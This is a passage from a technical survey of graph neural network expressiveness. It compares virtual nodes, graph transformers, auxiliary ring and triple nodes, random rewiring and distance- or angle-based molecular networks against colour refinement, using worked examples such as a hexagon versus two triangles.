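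A virtual node that averages the features also treats all distant nodes alike. Southern and colleagues prove that a small change to a node's feature has the same effect on node $i$ two layers later for every node more than two steps from $i$. Their modified version runs the ordinary update before averaging, so a node's influence depends on its surroundings. This raised accuracy on CIFAR10, a set of images converted to graphs, from 70.3% to 76.1%. Every node still receives the same average, so the modified version leaves the same graphs tied.

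### How much one node can carry

Even a short path can be a bottleneck when many messages have to pass through the same few nodes. Marcoccia studied this with a task called Two-Radius, in which $n$ source nodes and $n$ target nodes are all joined to a few central nodes. Source $i$ holds the label $\pi(i)$, where $\pi$ is a permutation, and target $i$ has to output that label. Every target is already two steps from every source, so a virtual node doesn't shorten any path.

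There are $n!$ permutations, and the information that reaches the targets must be different for each one. For 1,000 sources, this takes about 8,530 bits, but a single state of 256 32-bit numbers holds only 8,192. Even a large enough state fails if each target just adds the same function of the virtual node's state to a function of its own feature. When two sources swap labels 1 and 2, one target's output must go up by 1 and the other's must go down by 1, but the shared term changes both outputs by the same amount.

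Marcoccia therefore divides the shared state into rows. Each source computes a key that determines which row it writes to, and each target computes a query that determines which row it reads. In a second task, the root of a binary tree must retrieve the label of one particular leaf. With 32 leaves, networks scored 3.1% without a virtual node, 10.6% with an ordinary one, and 100% with the version divided into rows. The version with rows had about a tenth as many parameters as the ordinary virtual node. With 64 leaves, its score fell to 26.2%.

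A row that stores an average loses the number of items, as a mean aggregator does. Marcoccia solves this by including one fixed reference item in the average. Its share is 1/3 for the multiset {C, H} and 1/5 for {C, C, H, H}, so the network can recover the count. Marcoccia proves that averaging this way can reproduce one round of colour refinement on neighbourhoods of bounded size.

That theorem shows that the method can match colour refinement, not exceed it. Each node writes and reads according to its own feature, and tied graphs have equal multisets of features, so their rows end up with the same contents. As Marcoccia puts it, the memory "only organizes distinctions already present in the node states".

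### Virtual nodes and graph transformers

Graph transformers connect all pairs of nodes directly. A self-attention layer computes a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$ for each node $i$. Node $i$ then receives an average of the values $v_j$ of all nodes, weighted in proportion to $\exp(q_i^\top k_j)$. The amount of computation grows with the square of the number of nodes. In *On the Connection Between MPNN and Graph Transformer*, Cai, Hy and colleagues (2023) asked whether a virtual node could achieve the same effect with less computation.

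It can do so easily for linear attention, a faster variant that replaces $\exp(q_i^\top k_j)$ with a product $\phi(q_i)^\top \phi(k_j)$ for some fixed function $\phi$. The new feature of node $i$ is then

$$x_i' = \frac{\big(\sum_j v_j\, \phi(k_j)^\top\big)\, \phi(q_i)}{\big(\sum_j \phi(k_j)\big)^\top \phi(q_i)}.$$

Because the two sums do not depend on $i$, the virtual node can compute them once and send them to every node, which then combines them with its own query. Cai and colleagues prove that a network whose depth and width don't grow with $n$ can approximate this layer as closely as desired.

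Approximating full self-attention is harder. With a fixed number of layers, one construction needs a width on the order of $n^d$, where $d$ is the number of features per node. For 100 nodes with three features each, that means a width on the order of a million. A second construction keeps the width fixed but needs a number of layers proportional to $n$. It also requires strong assumptions about the features.

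None of this exceeds the colour-refinement bound, because self-attention by itself does not use the edges. In their proofs, Cai and colleagues set all messages along the original edges to zero. If every node starts with the feature 1, self-attention receives six identical inputs from the hexagon, the two triangles and a six-node path, so it cannot tell the three graphs apart, although message passing can distinguish the path from the other two.

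Graph transformers avoid this with positional encodings, which are numbers computed from the graph before training and added to the node features. Cai and colleagues include them in the input. A common choice uses the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of the Laplacian. The eigenvalues are 0, 1, 1, 3, 3 and 4 for the hexagon and 0, 0, 3, 3, 3 and 3 for the two triangles, so these encodings separate the pair before the first layer runs.

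*Distinguished in Uniform* (Rosenbluth, Tönshoff et al., 2024) shows that the universality results for graph transformers come from their positional encodings. If the encodings distinguish every pair of non-isomorphic graphs up to a given size, then a single message-passing layer, or even a two-layer network that ignores the edges, can also approximate every function on those graphs. But some of these encodings also differ between copies of the same graph. For example, a Laplacian eigenvector is equally valid with its sign reversed, so two copies of a molecule can receive different inputs.

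*A Weisfeiler-Leman Characterization of Global-Attention Graph Transformers for Mixed-Integer Linear Programs* proves that a broad class of transformers with global linear attention gives equal outputs for any two graphs that colour refinement cannot separate. Deng (2025), in *Virtual nodes for graph neural networks*, concludes that a single virtual node raises expressive power "to a level comparable with graph transformers". This is reasonable as a claim about approximating attention, but it doesn't mean that either architecture can separate tied graphs without encodings.

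Graph transformers and networks with a virtual node differ when one network has to work on graphs of every size. Rosenbluth and colleagues prove that a network whose virtual node sums the features can compute the square of the number of nodes. A standard graph transformer cannot, because attention computes an average and its output stays bounded. They also construct a function that the transformer can compute and the virtual-node network cannot. Neither result concerns the ties discussed here, and the first cannot help break them because tied graphs have the same number of nodes.

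### Papers that report more expressive power

Two papers from 2022 seem to contradict the proof above. In the first, according to Cai and colleagues, Hwang and colleagues analysed how virtual nodes affect the expressiveness of link representations. A link representation describes a pair of nodes and is used to predict whether an edge should join them. The proof compares whole graphs, so it doesn't rule out a gain for pairs of nodes in different graphs. Within one graph, however, a virtual node joined to every other node sends them all the same message, so any gain in what an ideal network can separate there must come from something else, such as attaching different virtual nodes to different groups of nodes.

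The second is *Boosting Graph Structure Learning with Dummy Nodes* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2022). They add a "dummy" node joined to every original node and mention a gain in expressive power. Their main theorem concerns the line graph, which has a node for each edge of the original graph and joins two nodes if their edges meet. Converting a graph to its line graph can lose information. For example, a triangle and a star with three arms both become a triangle. Liu and colleagues prove that with a dummy node added, a modified conversion can be reversed.

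The theorem therefore compares a conversion that loses information with one that doesn't. An adjacency matrix also contains all the information about a graph, but message passing doesn't use all of it. The line graph of a hexagon is a hexagon and that of a triangle is a triangle, so message passing still can't tell the graphs in the running example apart after a node joined to everything is added to their line graphs.

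### A node in the middle of each edge

Instead of attaching one auxiliary node to every other node, we can replace each edge with a new node joined to the edge's two ends. This turns the hexagon into a ring of 12 nodes and the two triangles into two rings of six. Message passing still can't tell the two graphs apart, even if the new nodes are marked, because in both graphs every original node has two marked neighbours and every marked node has two original ones.

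Adding a midpoint node to every edge does not break the tie for any tied pair. We can put the midpoints of all edges between classes $i$ and $j$ into one new class. Each of these midpoints has one neighbour in class $i$ and one in class $j$ (or two in class $i$, if $i = j$), and each node in class $i$ has $s_{ij}$ neighbours among them. The number of midpoints depends only on $n_i$ and $s_{ij}$, so it is the same in both graphs, and the enlarged partitions are equivalent. The midpoints can store edge features, but a message now needs two layers to cross an original edge.

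### A node for each ring

Suppose we add a node for each ring and join it to every node on that ring. The hexagon gets one ring node with six neighbours, and the two triangles get one ring node each, with three neighbours. One message-passing layer is then enough to separate the graphs. A readout that counts nodes separates them without any layers, because the hexagon graph now has seven nodes and the two-triangle graph has eight.

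The same addition separates decalin from bicyclopentyl. If we add nodes only for the smallest rings, each molecule gets two, but each added node has six neighbours in decalin and five in bicyclopentyl. After one more layer, each carbon atom's feature can include the size of its ring.

In both cases, the ring search finds the difference between the graphs before the network runs. Giving the readout a list of ring sizes would separate the same two pairs without any new nodes. But ring nodes also give each atom information about which rings it belongs to, and let atoms on the same ring exchange information in two steps. The search is quick for molecules, which have few rings. A general graph can have exponentially many cycles, so a program has to restrict the search, for example to cycles below a fixed length.

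### A node for each triple

A third option avoids the search by adding a node for every set of three original nodes, whether or not they form anything of interest. Each new node is joined to its three members and labelled with the number of edges among them. Both graphs in the running example have 20 triples, but their labels differ:

| Edges within the triple | Hexagon | Two triangles |
|---|---|---|
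| 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 12 | 18 |
| 2 | 6 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 |

A readout can separate the graphs from these labels alone. Without the labels, the triple nodes would not help, because every original node in both graphs belongs to exactly 10 triples. The labels record whether two neighbours of a node are neighbours of each other, which ordinary messages do not convey.

The number of auxiliary nodes grows with the cube of the number of original nodes. A graph with 1,000 nodes has 166,167,000 triples, so adding one node per triple creates more than 166,000 auxiliary nodes for each original node.

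Some graphs remain tied even with triple nodes, including the following two graphs of 16 nodes. In the first, the nodes are the squares of a 4 × 4 board, and two nodes are joined if they lie in the same row or column. In the second, the nodes are pairs of integers from 0 to 3, and two nodes are joined if their difference, modulo 4, is (1, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1) in either direction. In both graphs, every node has six neighbours and any two nodes have two neighbours in common. These numbers determine how many triples of each kind contain a given node, so all the original nodes look alike and the triple nodes cannot separate the graphs. Adding nodes only for triangles also fails, because every node lies on six triangles in both graphs.

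The two graphs differ in how a node's six neighbours are joined to one another. In the first graph they form two separate triangles, and in the second they form a hexagon. Adding a node for every set of four nodes would separate the graphs, since only the first contains four nodes that are all joined to one another, but a graph with 1,000 nodes would need more than 41 billion added nodes.

### Random attachment

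A fixed rule determines which nodes ring and triple nodes attach to. In *Probabilistic Graph Rewiring via Virtual Nodes*, Qian, Manolache and colleagues (2024) instead draw the attachments at random, using probabilities that a network learns. A first message-passing network gives each original node a score for each of $m$ virtual nodes. The method turns these scores into probabilities and draws exactly $k$ virtual nodes for each original node. A second network then passes messages through the enlarged graph, in which the virtual nodes also exchange messages with one another. Training adjusts both networks together, using an estimated gradient because the random draw has no derivative.

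The first network is an ordinary message-passing network, so it gives the same probabilities to all nodes of the same colour. If these probabilities were all 0 or 1, all nodes of the same colour would attach to the same virtual nodes, so the partitions would stay equivalent and no tie would break. Ties break only because the attachments are sampled at random, so two nodes with the same probabilities can attach to different virtual nodes.

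For example, suppose there are two distinguishable virtual nodes, and each node of the hexagon and the triangles attaches to one of them by a fair coin toss. Call an edge mixed if its ends attach to different virtual nodes. A network can count the mixed edges, and the probabilities of each count are:

| Mixed edges | Hexagon | Two triangles |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2/64 | 4/64 |
| 2 | 30/64 | 24/64 |
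| 4 | 30/64 | 36/64 |
| 6 | 2/64 | 0 |

If the attachments alternate around the hexagon, all six of its edges are mixed. Attachments cannot alternate all the way around a triangle, so a count of six mixed edges proves that the graph is not the two triangles. Qian and colleagues prove more generally that, for nodes that share their colour with others, some choice of probabilities separates the tied parts of two graphs with nonzero probability.

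However, the output may no longer be the same for two copies of one graph. If we draw attachments twice for the hexagon, the two counts differ with probability 56%, the same probability as when we draw once for the hexagon and once for the triangles. A difference between two single draws is therefore no evidence that the graphs are different. Averaging over many draws reduces the problem, since the expected output is the same for every copy of a graph, but each draw requires another run of the second network. In this example, we need 95 draws of the hexagon for a 95% chance of seeing a count of six at least once.

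Qian and colleagues limit the risk of separating isomorphic graphs by using randomness only where it is needed. If a node has a colour of its own, the first network can make its attachment almost certain. Nearly all large random graphs consist entirely of such nodes, so the network can make the probability of separating almost any isomorphic pair as low as desired. This guarantee does not cover the hexagon, whose nodes all share one colour, or other highly symmetric molecules.

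The random-attachment network solved EXP and CSL, two test sets on which networks limited by colour refinement do no better than chance. It also had the lowest error on 12 of the 13 properties tested in QM9. However, virtual nodes shorten paths as well as break ties, and the comparison doesn't separate the two effects. On a peptide dataset, the network took 2.98 seconds per training epoch, compared with 2.68 for the same kind of network without virtual nodes and 7.81 for a graph transformer. It used 1.9 GB of memory, compared with 22.2 GB for the transformer.

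## Does 3D geometry help when every edge has the same length?

The auxiliary nodes that broke ties added information that message passing could not compute, such as a list of rings or a random choice. Positions in space can also add new information, and molecular data often includes them. How much of this information a network can use depends on which measurements its messages contain.

### The hexagon and triangles in space

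The six nodes of the hexagon sit at equal steps around a circle of radius 1, so each side has length 1. The other graph becomes two equilateral triangles with sides of length 1, ten units apart. An edge joins any two nodes at most 1.5 apart. This rule produces exactly the edges we want, because hexagon nodes that are not neighbours are either 1.73 or 2 apart.

In a distance-only network, the only geometric input is the length of each edge. SchNet, a network for predicting molecular properties, works this way. Joshi and colleagues write its update as

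$$h_v^{(t)} = h_v^{(t-1)} + \sum_{u \in N(v)} f\big(h_u^{(t-1)}, d_{uv}\big),$$

where $d_{uv}$ is the distance between $u$ and $v$. Suppose all the nodes start alike, and $f$ multiplies the neighbour's feature by $w(d_{uv})$, where $w$ is any function of distance. Every edge has length 1, so each neighbour's feature gets the same weight $w(1)$, and both graphs give the same output, as they did without positions. However complicated $w$ is, the network only ever uses its value at 1.

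### Equal lengths add nothing

Distance-only networks can separate any two graphs whose edges all have the same length $\ell$ if and only if colour refinement can separate them without the positions. Joshi and colleagues prove this by comparing ordinary colour refinement with a version that labels each edge with its length. The labelled version sets the limit on which graphs distance-only networks can separate.

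Let $k_v^{(t)}$ be the ordinary colour of node $v$ after $t$ rounds, and $c_v^{(t)}$ its colour when the edges have length labels. We show by induction on $t$ that two nodes have the same $c^{(t)}$ exactly when they have the same $k^{(t)}$. This is true at $t = 0$, because both colours then record only the input feature.

Now assume it for $t - 1$. Two nodes $v$ and $w$ have the same $c$ after round $t$ exactly when their old colours agree and

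$$\{\!\!\{\, (\ell, c_u^{(t-1)}) : u \in N(v) \,\}\!\!\} = \{\!\!\{\, (\ell, c_u^{(t-1)}) : u \in N(w) \,\}\!\!\}.$$

Every pair contains the same $\ell$, so deleting it from both sides doesn't change whether they are equal. By assumption, the remaining colours match exactly when the ordinary colours match, which is the condition for $v$ and $w$ to have the same $k$ after round $t$. Both procedures therefore give the same classes in every round.

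The edge length must be the same in both graphs. If the hexagon has sides of length 1 and the triangles have sides of length 1.1, one layer separates them.

Unequal edge lengths can also be uninformative. If the length of an edge depends only on the final colours of its two ends, it adds no information to those colours. For example, adding hydrogens to the hexagon and the triangles introduces a second bond length, but only between carbon and hydrogen, so the network still cannot tell the two graphs apart.

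Many of the earlier pairs therefore remain indistinguishable in 3D. For example, we can draw decalin as two regular hexagons that share a side, and bicyclopentyl as two regular pentagons joined by a bond, with all eleven edges of each graph equal to 1. A distance-only network cannot tell these drawings apart. But some graphs in the earlier pairs cannot be drawn with equal edges. One pair was the triangular prism and the graph in which each of three nodes is joined to each of three others. The second graph cannot have six distinct nodes and equal edges in 3D, because at most two points can be at distance 1 from three given points.

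### When the lengths differ

Different edge lengths act as edge labels and can let the network distinguish graphs it otherwise could not. If the sides of the hexagon alternate between lengths 1 and 1.1, one layer distinguishes it from any two triangles with sides of these lengths, for the same reason as with alternating single and double bonds.

Other patterns of edge lengths still leave the graphs indistinguishable. Take two triangles, each with sides 1, 1.1 and 1.2, and a hexagon with sides 1, 1.1, 1.2, 1, 1.1, 1.2 in order. Wrapping the hexagon twice around one of the triangles matches every edge with an edge of the same length. The hexagon therefore covers the triangle even when edges are labelled by length, so a distance-only network gives the hexagon and the pair of triangles the same output at every depth.

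This tie depends on some lengths being exactly equal. In *On the Expressive Power of Sparse Geometric MPNNs*, Sverdlov and Dym (2024) study generic positions, whose coordinates satisfy no nonzero polynomial equation with rational coefficients. All positions except a set of measure zero are generic. In generic positions, no two distances are equal, so each length identifies one edge, and the two nodes with an edge of that length must be its ends. One layer with injective functions therefore captures the whole graph and always distinguishes a generic hexagon from two triangles.

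A graph and its edge lengths may not determine its shape. A hexagon made of six rods with flexible joints can bend without changing any length, so a distance-only network gives two differently bent hexagons the same output. Sverdlov and Dym prove that a maximally expressive distance-only network separates a generic geometric graph from every different one exactly when the underlying graph is generically globally rigid. A graph is generically globally rigid if, for generic positions, the edge lengths determine all the positions up to a rigid motion.

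Few molecules are generically globally rigid in 3D if the edges are only the chemical bonds. A generically globally rigid graph with at least five nodes must stay connected when any three nodes are removed, so every node needs at least four neighbours, but a hydrogen atom normally has only one.

Small differences in edge length may also help little in practice. Pozdnyakov and Ceriotti (2022), in *Incompleteness of graph neural networks for points clouds in three dimensions*, point out that a smooth model gives similar predictions for all structures close to a pair it cannot tell apart. Changing the hexagon's sides by a thousandth makes the pair distinguishable, but the model's two outputs may still be almost equal.

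### Angles and DimeNet

Adjacent edges meet at 120 degrees in the regular hexagon and at 60 degrees in the triangles. Gasteiger, Groß and Günnemann (2020), in *Directional Message Passing for Molecular Graphs*, use this pair to motivate DimeNet, a network whose messages depend on angles. They also give a physical reason for using angles. Classical models calculate a molecule's energy by adding terms for bond lengths, angles between bonds, rotations about bonds, and interactions between unbonded atoms. Distance-only networks do not receive the angles or rotations directly.

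A network can sometimes compute angles from edge lengths. Pozdnyakov and Ceriotti trained SchNet to predict the angles of triangles of varying shape. After two layers, a corner's feature can include the lengths of all three sides, which determine the angles. This works because every input is a triangle. If hexagons were also possible, the network would also need information about whether a node's two neighbours are neighbours of each other, which the computation tree does not contain.

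DimeNet stores a feature $m_{ji}$ for each edge in each direction, which acts as the message from $j$ to $i$. Written with its distances and angle explicit, the update is

$$m_{ji}^{(t)} = U\Big(m_{ji}^{(t-1)},\ \sum_{k \in N(j) \setminus \{i\}} F\big(m_{kj}^{(t-1)},\ d_{ji},\ d_{kj},\ \alpha_{kji}\big)\Big),$$

where $\alpha_{kji}$ is the angle at $j$ between the edges to $k$ and $i$. The feature of node $i$ is the sum of its incoming messages $m_{ji}$. The sum over $k$ leaves out $i$, so a message never goes straight back along the edge it has just used, as in the walks that form the universal cover.

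For example, suppose every message starts at 1, $F$ multiplies the incoming message by the cosine of the angle, and $U$ adds the result to the old message.

| Graph | Angle | Cosine | Message after one layer | Node feature | Sum over six nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hexagon | 120° | −1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 6 |
| Two triangles | 60° | 1/2 | 3/2 | 3 | 18 |

DimeNet's error on QM9 rose by around 26% when Gasteiger and colleagues removed the angles. This shows that angles help the network learn, but not that they help by separating structures it couldn't otherwise tell apart. The network connected all atoms within 5 ångströms of each other, far more pairs than are bonded, and distances between unbonded atoms already separate the hexagon from the triangles.

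Using angles also requires more computation. According to *Fast and Uncertainty-Aware Directional Message Passing for Non-Equilibrium Molecules* (2020), DimeNet has about 15 messages per atom on QM9 and about 15 angles per message, or roughly 225 angles per atom.

### Two graphs on the corners of a cube

Garg and colleagues construct a pair of graphs that DimeNet cannot separate from the bonds alone. Both use the eight corners of a cube with sides of length 1. Writing 110 for the corner (1, 1, 0), the edges are:

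- **One ring of eight:** 000–100–110–010–011–111–101–001–000.
- **Two squares:** 000–100–110–010–000 and 001–101–111–011–001.

Every edge in both graphs is a side of the cube, so its length is 1. Any two sides of a cube that meet at a corner are perpendicular, so every angle is 90 degrees.

Each graph has eight edges and therefore 16 messages, one in each direction along each edge. Every node has two neighbours, so each message depends on exactly one other message, over edges of length 1 and at an angle of 90 degrees. If all the messages start equal, they stay equal after every layer, and all 16 nodes across the two graphs have the same feature. DimeNet therefore cannot determine the length of the shortest or longest cycle, which is eight in the ring and four in the squares. It also cannot determine the number of cycles, the diameter or the radius.

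This example works only if the list of bonds is given, because some corners are 1 apart without an edge between them. A rule that joined all nodes at distance 1 would produce the whole cube in both cases. We can remove this requirement by bending the ring into a crown, with its eight nodes at equal steps around a circle of radius 1 and every other node raised by about 0.644. All the sides still have length 1 and all the angles are still 90 degrees, but unbonded nodes are now at least 1.41 apart. If we also move the two squares far apart, a cutoff of 1.2 gives exactly the right edges, and DimeNet still cannot tell the two graphs apart.

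The tie disappears if edges join all pairs of nodes. *On the Completeness of Invariant Geometric Deep Learning Models* (2024) proves that DimeNet can then tell any two different point clouds apart, under suitable conditions on its functions.

### Twists across a bond

The ring and the squares differ in how their edges twist. In a chain of four nodes c–a–b–d, the dihedral angle is the angle between the edges a–c and b–d when we look along the edge a–b. It is 0 degrees if c and d are on the same side and 180 degrees if they are on opposite sides. We ignore its sign, because mirror images count as the same. Each edge in these graphs is the middle of one such chain, which gives eight dihedral angles per graph:

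| Graph | Dihedral angles |
|---|---|
| Two squares | 0° eight times |
| Ring on the cube | 0° four times, 90° four times |
| Crown-shaped ring | about 114.5° eight times |

A network that receives these angles can separate either form of the ring from the squares in one layer. Garg and colleagues proposed adding these angles to DimeNet. *GemNet* (2021) describes a similar network whose messages use sets of four atoms, with two bond angles and one dihedral angle for each set. Joshi and colleagues call this version GemNet-Q to distinguish it from GemNet-T, which uses only distances and the angles within triples of atoms.

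Not every network that uses dihedral angles can separate the ring from the squares. *Symmetry-Informed Geometric Representation for Molecules, Proteins, and Crystalline Materials* (2023) compares GemNet with SphereNet, which measures twists among the neighbours of a single node. If the edges are the bonds alone, each node in the ring and the squares has only two neighbours, so SphereNet has no third direction from which to measure a twist and cannot tell the two apart. SphereNet also needs less computation, growing in proportion to $nk^2$ for $n$ atoms with $k$ neighbours each, compared with $nk^3$ for GemNet.

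Dihedral angles leave other ties in place. Consider a hexagon on the cube, 000–100–110–111–011–001–000. Its edges run along the three axes in turn, so every angle and every dihedral angle is 90 degrees. A ring of 12 nodes can have the same angles if its edges follow these steps:

$$+x,\ +y,\ +z,\ +x,\ -y,\ +z,\ -x,\ -y,\ -z,\ -x,\ +y,\ -z.$$

The steps return to the start without visiting any other point twice. The resulting ring has 12 nodes, as does a graph made of two of the hexagons placed far apart. The two graphs have the same lengths, angles and unsigned dihedral angles. Every message therefore has the same inputs in both, and a network that uses only these measurements on the bonds cannot tell them apart.

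### Body order within a neighbourhood

The body order of a measurement is the number of nodes it involves: two for a distance, three for an angle and four for a dihedral angle. Joshi and colleagues use body order to define a sequence of tests. In each round of the $k$-body test, a node collects every rotation-invariant measurement that involves at most $k$ nodes from among itself and its neighbours. The two-body test uses only the distances to the neighbours, and the three-body test adds the angles between neighbours.

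Each test is at least as powerful as the one before, because it includes all the earlier measurements. Joshi and colleagues prove that each test is strictly more powerful for every $k$ up to 5. For $k = 3$, they use two neighbourhoods with the same distances but different angles. For $k = 4$ and $k = 5$, they use pairs of neighbourhoods that Pozdnyakov and colleagues published in 2020.

They also trained single-layer networks to tell such neighbourhoods apart. Each column below covers a pair of neighbourhoods that measurements of the stated body order cannot separate. Guessing gives 50% accuracy. MACE is a network with an adjustable body order.

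| Network | Body order | Two-body pair (%) | Three-body pair (%) | Four-body pair (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SchNet | 2 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| DimeNet | 3 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| SphereNet | 4 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| MACE | 5 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The results match the theory exactly, but they concern neighbourhoods with several nodes around a centre. In the ring and the squares on the cube, each neighbourhood contains only three nodes, so the three-body test already captures its whole shape, and the four-body and five-body tests add no information.

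The term "four-body" can therefore be misleading. *Is Distance Matrix Enough for Geometric Deep Learning?* (2023) describes GemNet's dihedral angles, which involve four nodes, as 4-order information. These nodes form a chain across a bond, and the angles measured across it separate the ring from the squares. The four-body test of Joshi and colleagues takes all its nodes from one neighbourhood and does not separate them.

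### Two definitions of an invariant network

The definition of "invariant network" also varies between papers. All the definitions require the features that nodes exchange to stay the same when the input rotates, but they differ in which measurements they allow.

Following Pozdnyakov and Ceriotti, Sverdlov and Dym let each node use only its neighbours' features and the lengths of the edges to them. Joshi and colleagues let a node use all the vectors to its neighbours, as long as the resulting feature doesn't change under rotation. This lets the node measure the whole shape of its neighbourhood, including all the angles. Sverdlov and Dym note that this difference looks minor but makes the second kind of network "significantly stronger".

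Which theorems are true depends on how an invariant architecture is defined. For example, if the only edges in water are its two oxygen-hydrogen bonds, a network that uses only edge lengths gives the same output for a bent molecule and a straight one, because the lengths do not determine the angle between the bonds. A network that can measure the oxygen atom's whole neighbourhood separates them. Sverdlov's statement that invariant architectures need generic global rigidity therefore holds for the definition based on edge lengths, but not for the one used by Joshi and colleagues.

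Joshi and colleagues prove that invariant networks cannot determine dihedral angles if they measure only one neighbourhood at a time. Their example is a pair of five-node graphs in which all corresponding neighbourhoods have the same shape, but one graph fits in a box of volume 8 and the other needs a box of volume 16. GemNet-Q also makes invariant predictions, but the theorem does not cover it because it computes dihedral angles from atoms up to two bonds apart.

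## Are the distances between all pairs of points enough?

When all edges have the same length, the lengths add nothing, but the distances between nodes that are not neighbours may still differ. We can give the network these distances by joining every pair of nodes and labelling each edge with its length. The full table of distances determines the shape, since two sets of points with the same table differ only by a rigid motion. A distance-only network, however, never receives the table as a whole. Each node collects an unordered list of distances and features, and the corresponding version of colour refinement is

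$$c_v^{(t)} = \mathrm{HASH}\Big(c_v^{(t-1)},\ \{\!\!\{\, (d_{uv},\, c_u^{(t-1)}) : u \neq v \,\}\!\!\}\Big).$$

Whether this separates the hexagon from the two triangles depends on where we put the triangles.

### Two placements of the triangles

In the hexagon with sides of length 1, every node is 1 away from its two neighbours, √3 ≈ 1.732 from the next two nodes, and 2 from the opposite node. For the other graph, we place two equilateral triangles with sides of length 1 in parallel planes √(8/3) ≈ 1.633 apart, with both centres on a common axis. Every corner is then 1/√3 from the axis. If two corners lie in different planes and their directions from the axis differ by an angle δ, the squared distance between them is

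$$\tfrac{2}{3}(1 - \cos\delta) + \tfrac{8}{3}.$$

If one triangle is directly above the other, δ is 0° for one corner and 120° for the other two. If we turn the upper triangle by 60°, δ is 60° for two corners and 180° for the third.

| Arrangement | Distances from every node |
|---|---|
| Hexagon | 1, 1, 1.732, 1.732, 2 |
| Triangles stacked directly | 1, 1, 1.633, 1.915, 1.915 |
| Triangles with one turned 60° | 1, 1, 1.732, 1.732, 2 |

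A distance-only network can tell the hexagon from the stacked triangles after one layer. The turned triangles, however, have the same distances as the hexagon, since the formula gives squared distances of 3, 3 and 4. All twelve nodes therefore receive the same list in every layer, so the network cannot tell the hexagon from the turned triangles however many layers it has, even though it receives every distance.

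Changing the cutoff does not help, because a cutoff removes the same entries from all twelve lists. For example, a cutoff of 1.5 leaves only the six edges of length 1 in each graph.

The tie depends on the exact gap between the planes. If the turned triangles are 1.6 apart, the three longer distances become 1.701, 1.701 and 1.973, and one layer is enough to tell them from the hexagon. If the triangles are stacked directly, no gap produces a tie with the hexagon.

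### Three pairs of opposite points

The hexagon and the turned triangles both consist of three pairs of opposite points on a sphere of radius 1. Each point is at distance 2 from its opposite, and in each of the other two pairs it is at distance 1 from one point and √3 from the other. Every node therefore has the same list of distances, whichever member of each pair is nearer.

The two shapes differ in how the pairs at distance 1 fit together. In the turned triangles, we can take $a$, $b$ and $c$ to be the corners of one triangle, all at distance 1 from each other. In the hexagon, three consecutive nodes have distances 1, 1 and √3. Replacing any of the three by its opposite node switches two of these distances between 1 and √3, so the number of √3 distances stays odd. No choice of one node from each opposite pair therefore gives three distances of 1.

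This works for many other arrangements, and the points need not lie on one sphere. The squared distances from $a$ to $b$ and to $-b$ are

$$|a|^2 + |b|^2 - 2\,a \cdot b \quad\text{and}\quad |a|^2 + |b|^2 + 2\,a \cdot b.$$

Suppose a second arrangement has the same lengths and dot products, except that $a \cdot b$ has the opposite sign. The two distances swap places, and every node's list stays the same. But the product $(a \cdot b)(b \cdot c)(c \cdot a)$ changes sign, which neither a rigid motion nor a different choice of points from the pairs can cause. The arrangements are therefore different unless one of the dot products is zero. The product is −1/8 for the hexagon and 1/8 for the turned triangles.

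*Is Distance Matrix Enough for Geometric Deep Learning?* gives the closest published example, with both sets of points taken from the 12 vertices of a regular icosahedron. One set is a pair of equilateral triangles and the other is a ring of six vertices. With edges of length 1, the distances from any point to the other five in its set are 1, 1, 1.618, 1.618 and 1.902. The construction is the same as ours except that the ring zigzags instead of lying flat.

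The same paper lists more pairs of point sets that the network cannot tell apart. In one pair, the first set forms two regular pentagons and the second forms a ring of ten nodes, all taken from the vertices of a dodecahedron. Other examples combine vertices of a cube with vertices of an octahedron, and the network cannot tell these apart whatever the relative size of the two solids.

### The counterexample of Pozdnyakov and Ceriotti

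Pozdnyakov and Ceriotti published the first known pair of 3D structures that a distance-only network cannot tell apart at any cutoff. Each structure is a chain that repeats along a line, with six points per period in three pairs: C and C′, V and V′, and W and W′. In each pair, the primed point is half a period further along the line, with its height reversed. The two structures are identical except that the heights of C and C′ are reversed in the second.

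Wrapping a whole number of periods around an axis gives a finite structure. The table shows the result for a single period, with parameters from a 2026 experiment described below. Angles are measured around the axis.

| Points | Distance from the axis | Angles | Heights in the first structure | Heights in the second structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, C′ | 1.137 | 90°, 270° | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| W, W′ | 0.937 | 180°, 0° | 0.7, −0.7 | 0.7, −0.7 |
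| V, V′ | 1.037 | 72°, 252° | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

In the first structure, C is 1.503 from W and 2.249 from W′. In the second, these two distances are swapped. In each structure, C′ has the same two distances as C but in the opposite order, and all the other distances are the same in both. After one round of refinement, W and W′ share a colour, so C has one neighbour of that colour at 1.503 and one at 2.249 in both structures. Later rounds can't split any of the three pairs.

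V and V′ make the structures different. Without them, a half turn about the horizontal line through the axis at 90° would map the first structure onto the second. With one period, the points again form three opposite pairs, so this is the sign change described above. With more periods, the points don't form such pairs, but the distances swap in the same way.

This construction has seven free parameters: the period and two coordinates each for C, W and V. The ties therefore form a seven-dimensional family. A general periodic arrangement of six points has 15 degrees of freedom up to rigid motion, so an arrangement must satisfy eight conditions to belong to the family. Adding more pairs of the V or W type gives larger structures that still tie, but each added pair brings four more conditions.

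### Water, ethene and carbon

The construction covers some plausible chemical structures. Two periods contain 12 points, the number of atoms in four water molecules. Pozdnyakov and Ceriotti computed the energies of three such pairs, relative to four separate water molecules. A network that gives both members of a pair the same output does best by predicting their average energy, so its error on each is half the difference between their energies.

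| Pair | First energy (eV) | Second energy (eV) | Error if both get the average (eV) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.92 | 2.43 | 1.675 |
| 2 | 0.39 | 2.07 | 0.84 |
| 3 | −0.65 | 0.04 | 0.345 |

The root-mean-square error over the three pairs is therefore at least about 1.1 eV. For comparison, the most stable arrangement of four water molecules is 1.45 eV lower in energy than the separate molecules, and thermal energies at room temperature are about 0.025 eV. The first structure of pair 1 is a mildly distorted version of that arrangement. Varying the parameters produced hundreds of other tied pairs with comparable energies.

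They then trained SchNet on 10,000 clusters of two water molecules, 5,000 of three and 2,000 of four. For comparison, they trained a simpler model on SOAP features, which describe an atom's surroundings by distances and angles. More data reduced the errors of both models on ordinary clusters, but only the SOAP model's error on the tied pairs fell below the limit. Even that model had a much larger error on these pairs than on the rest of the test data, so the pairs may be difficult for other reasons too.

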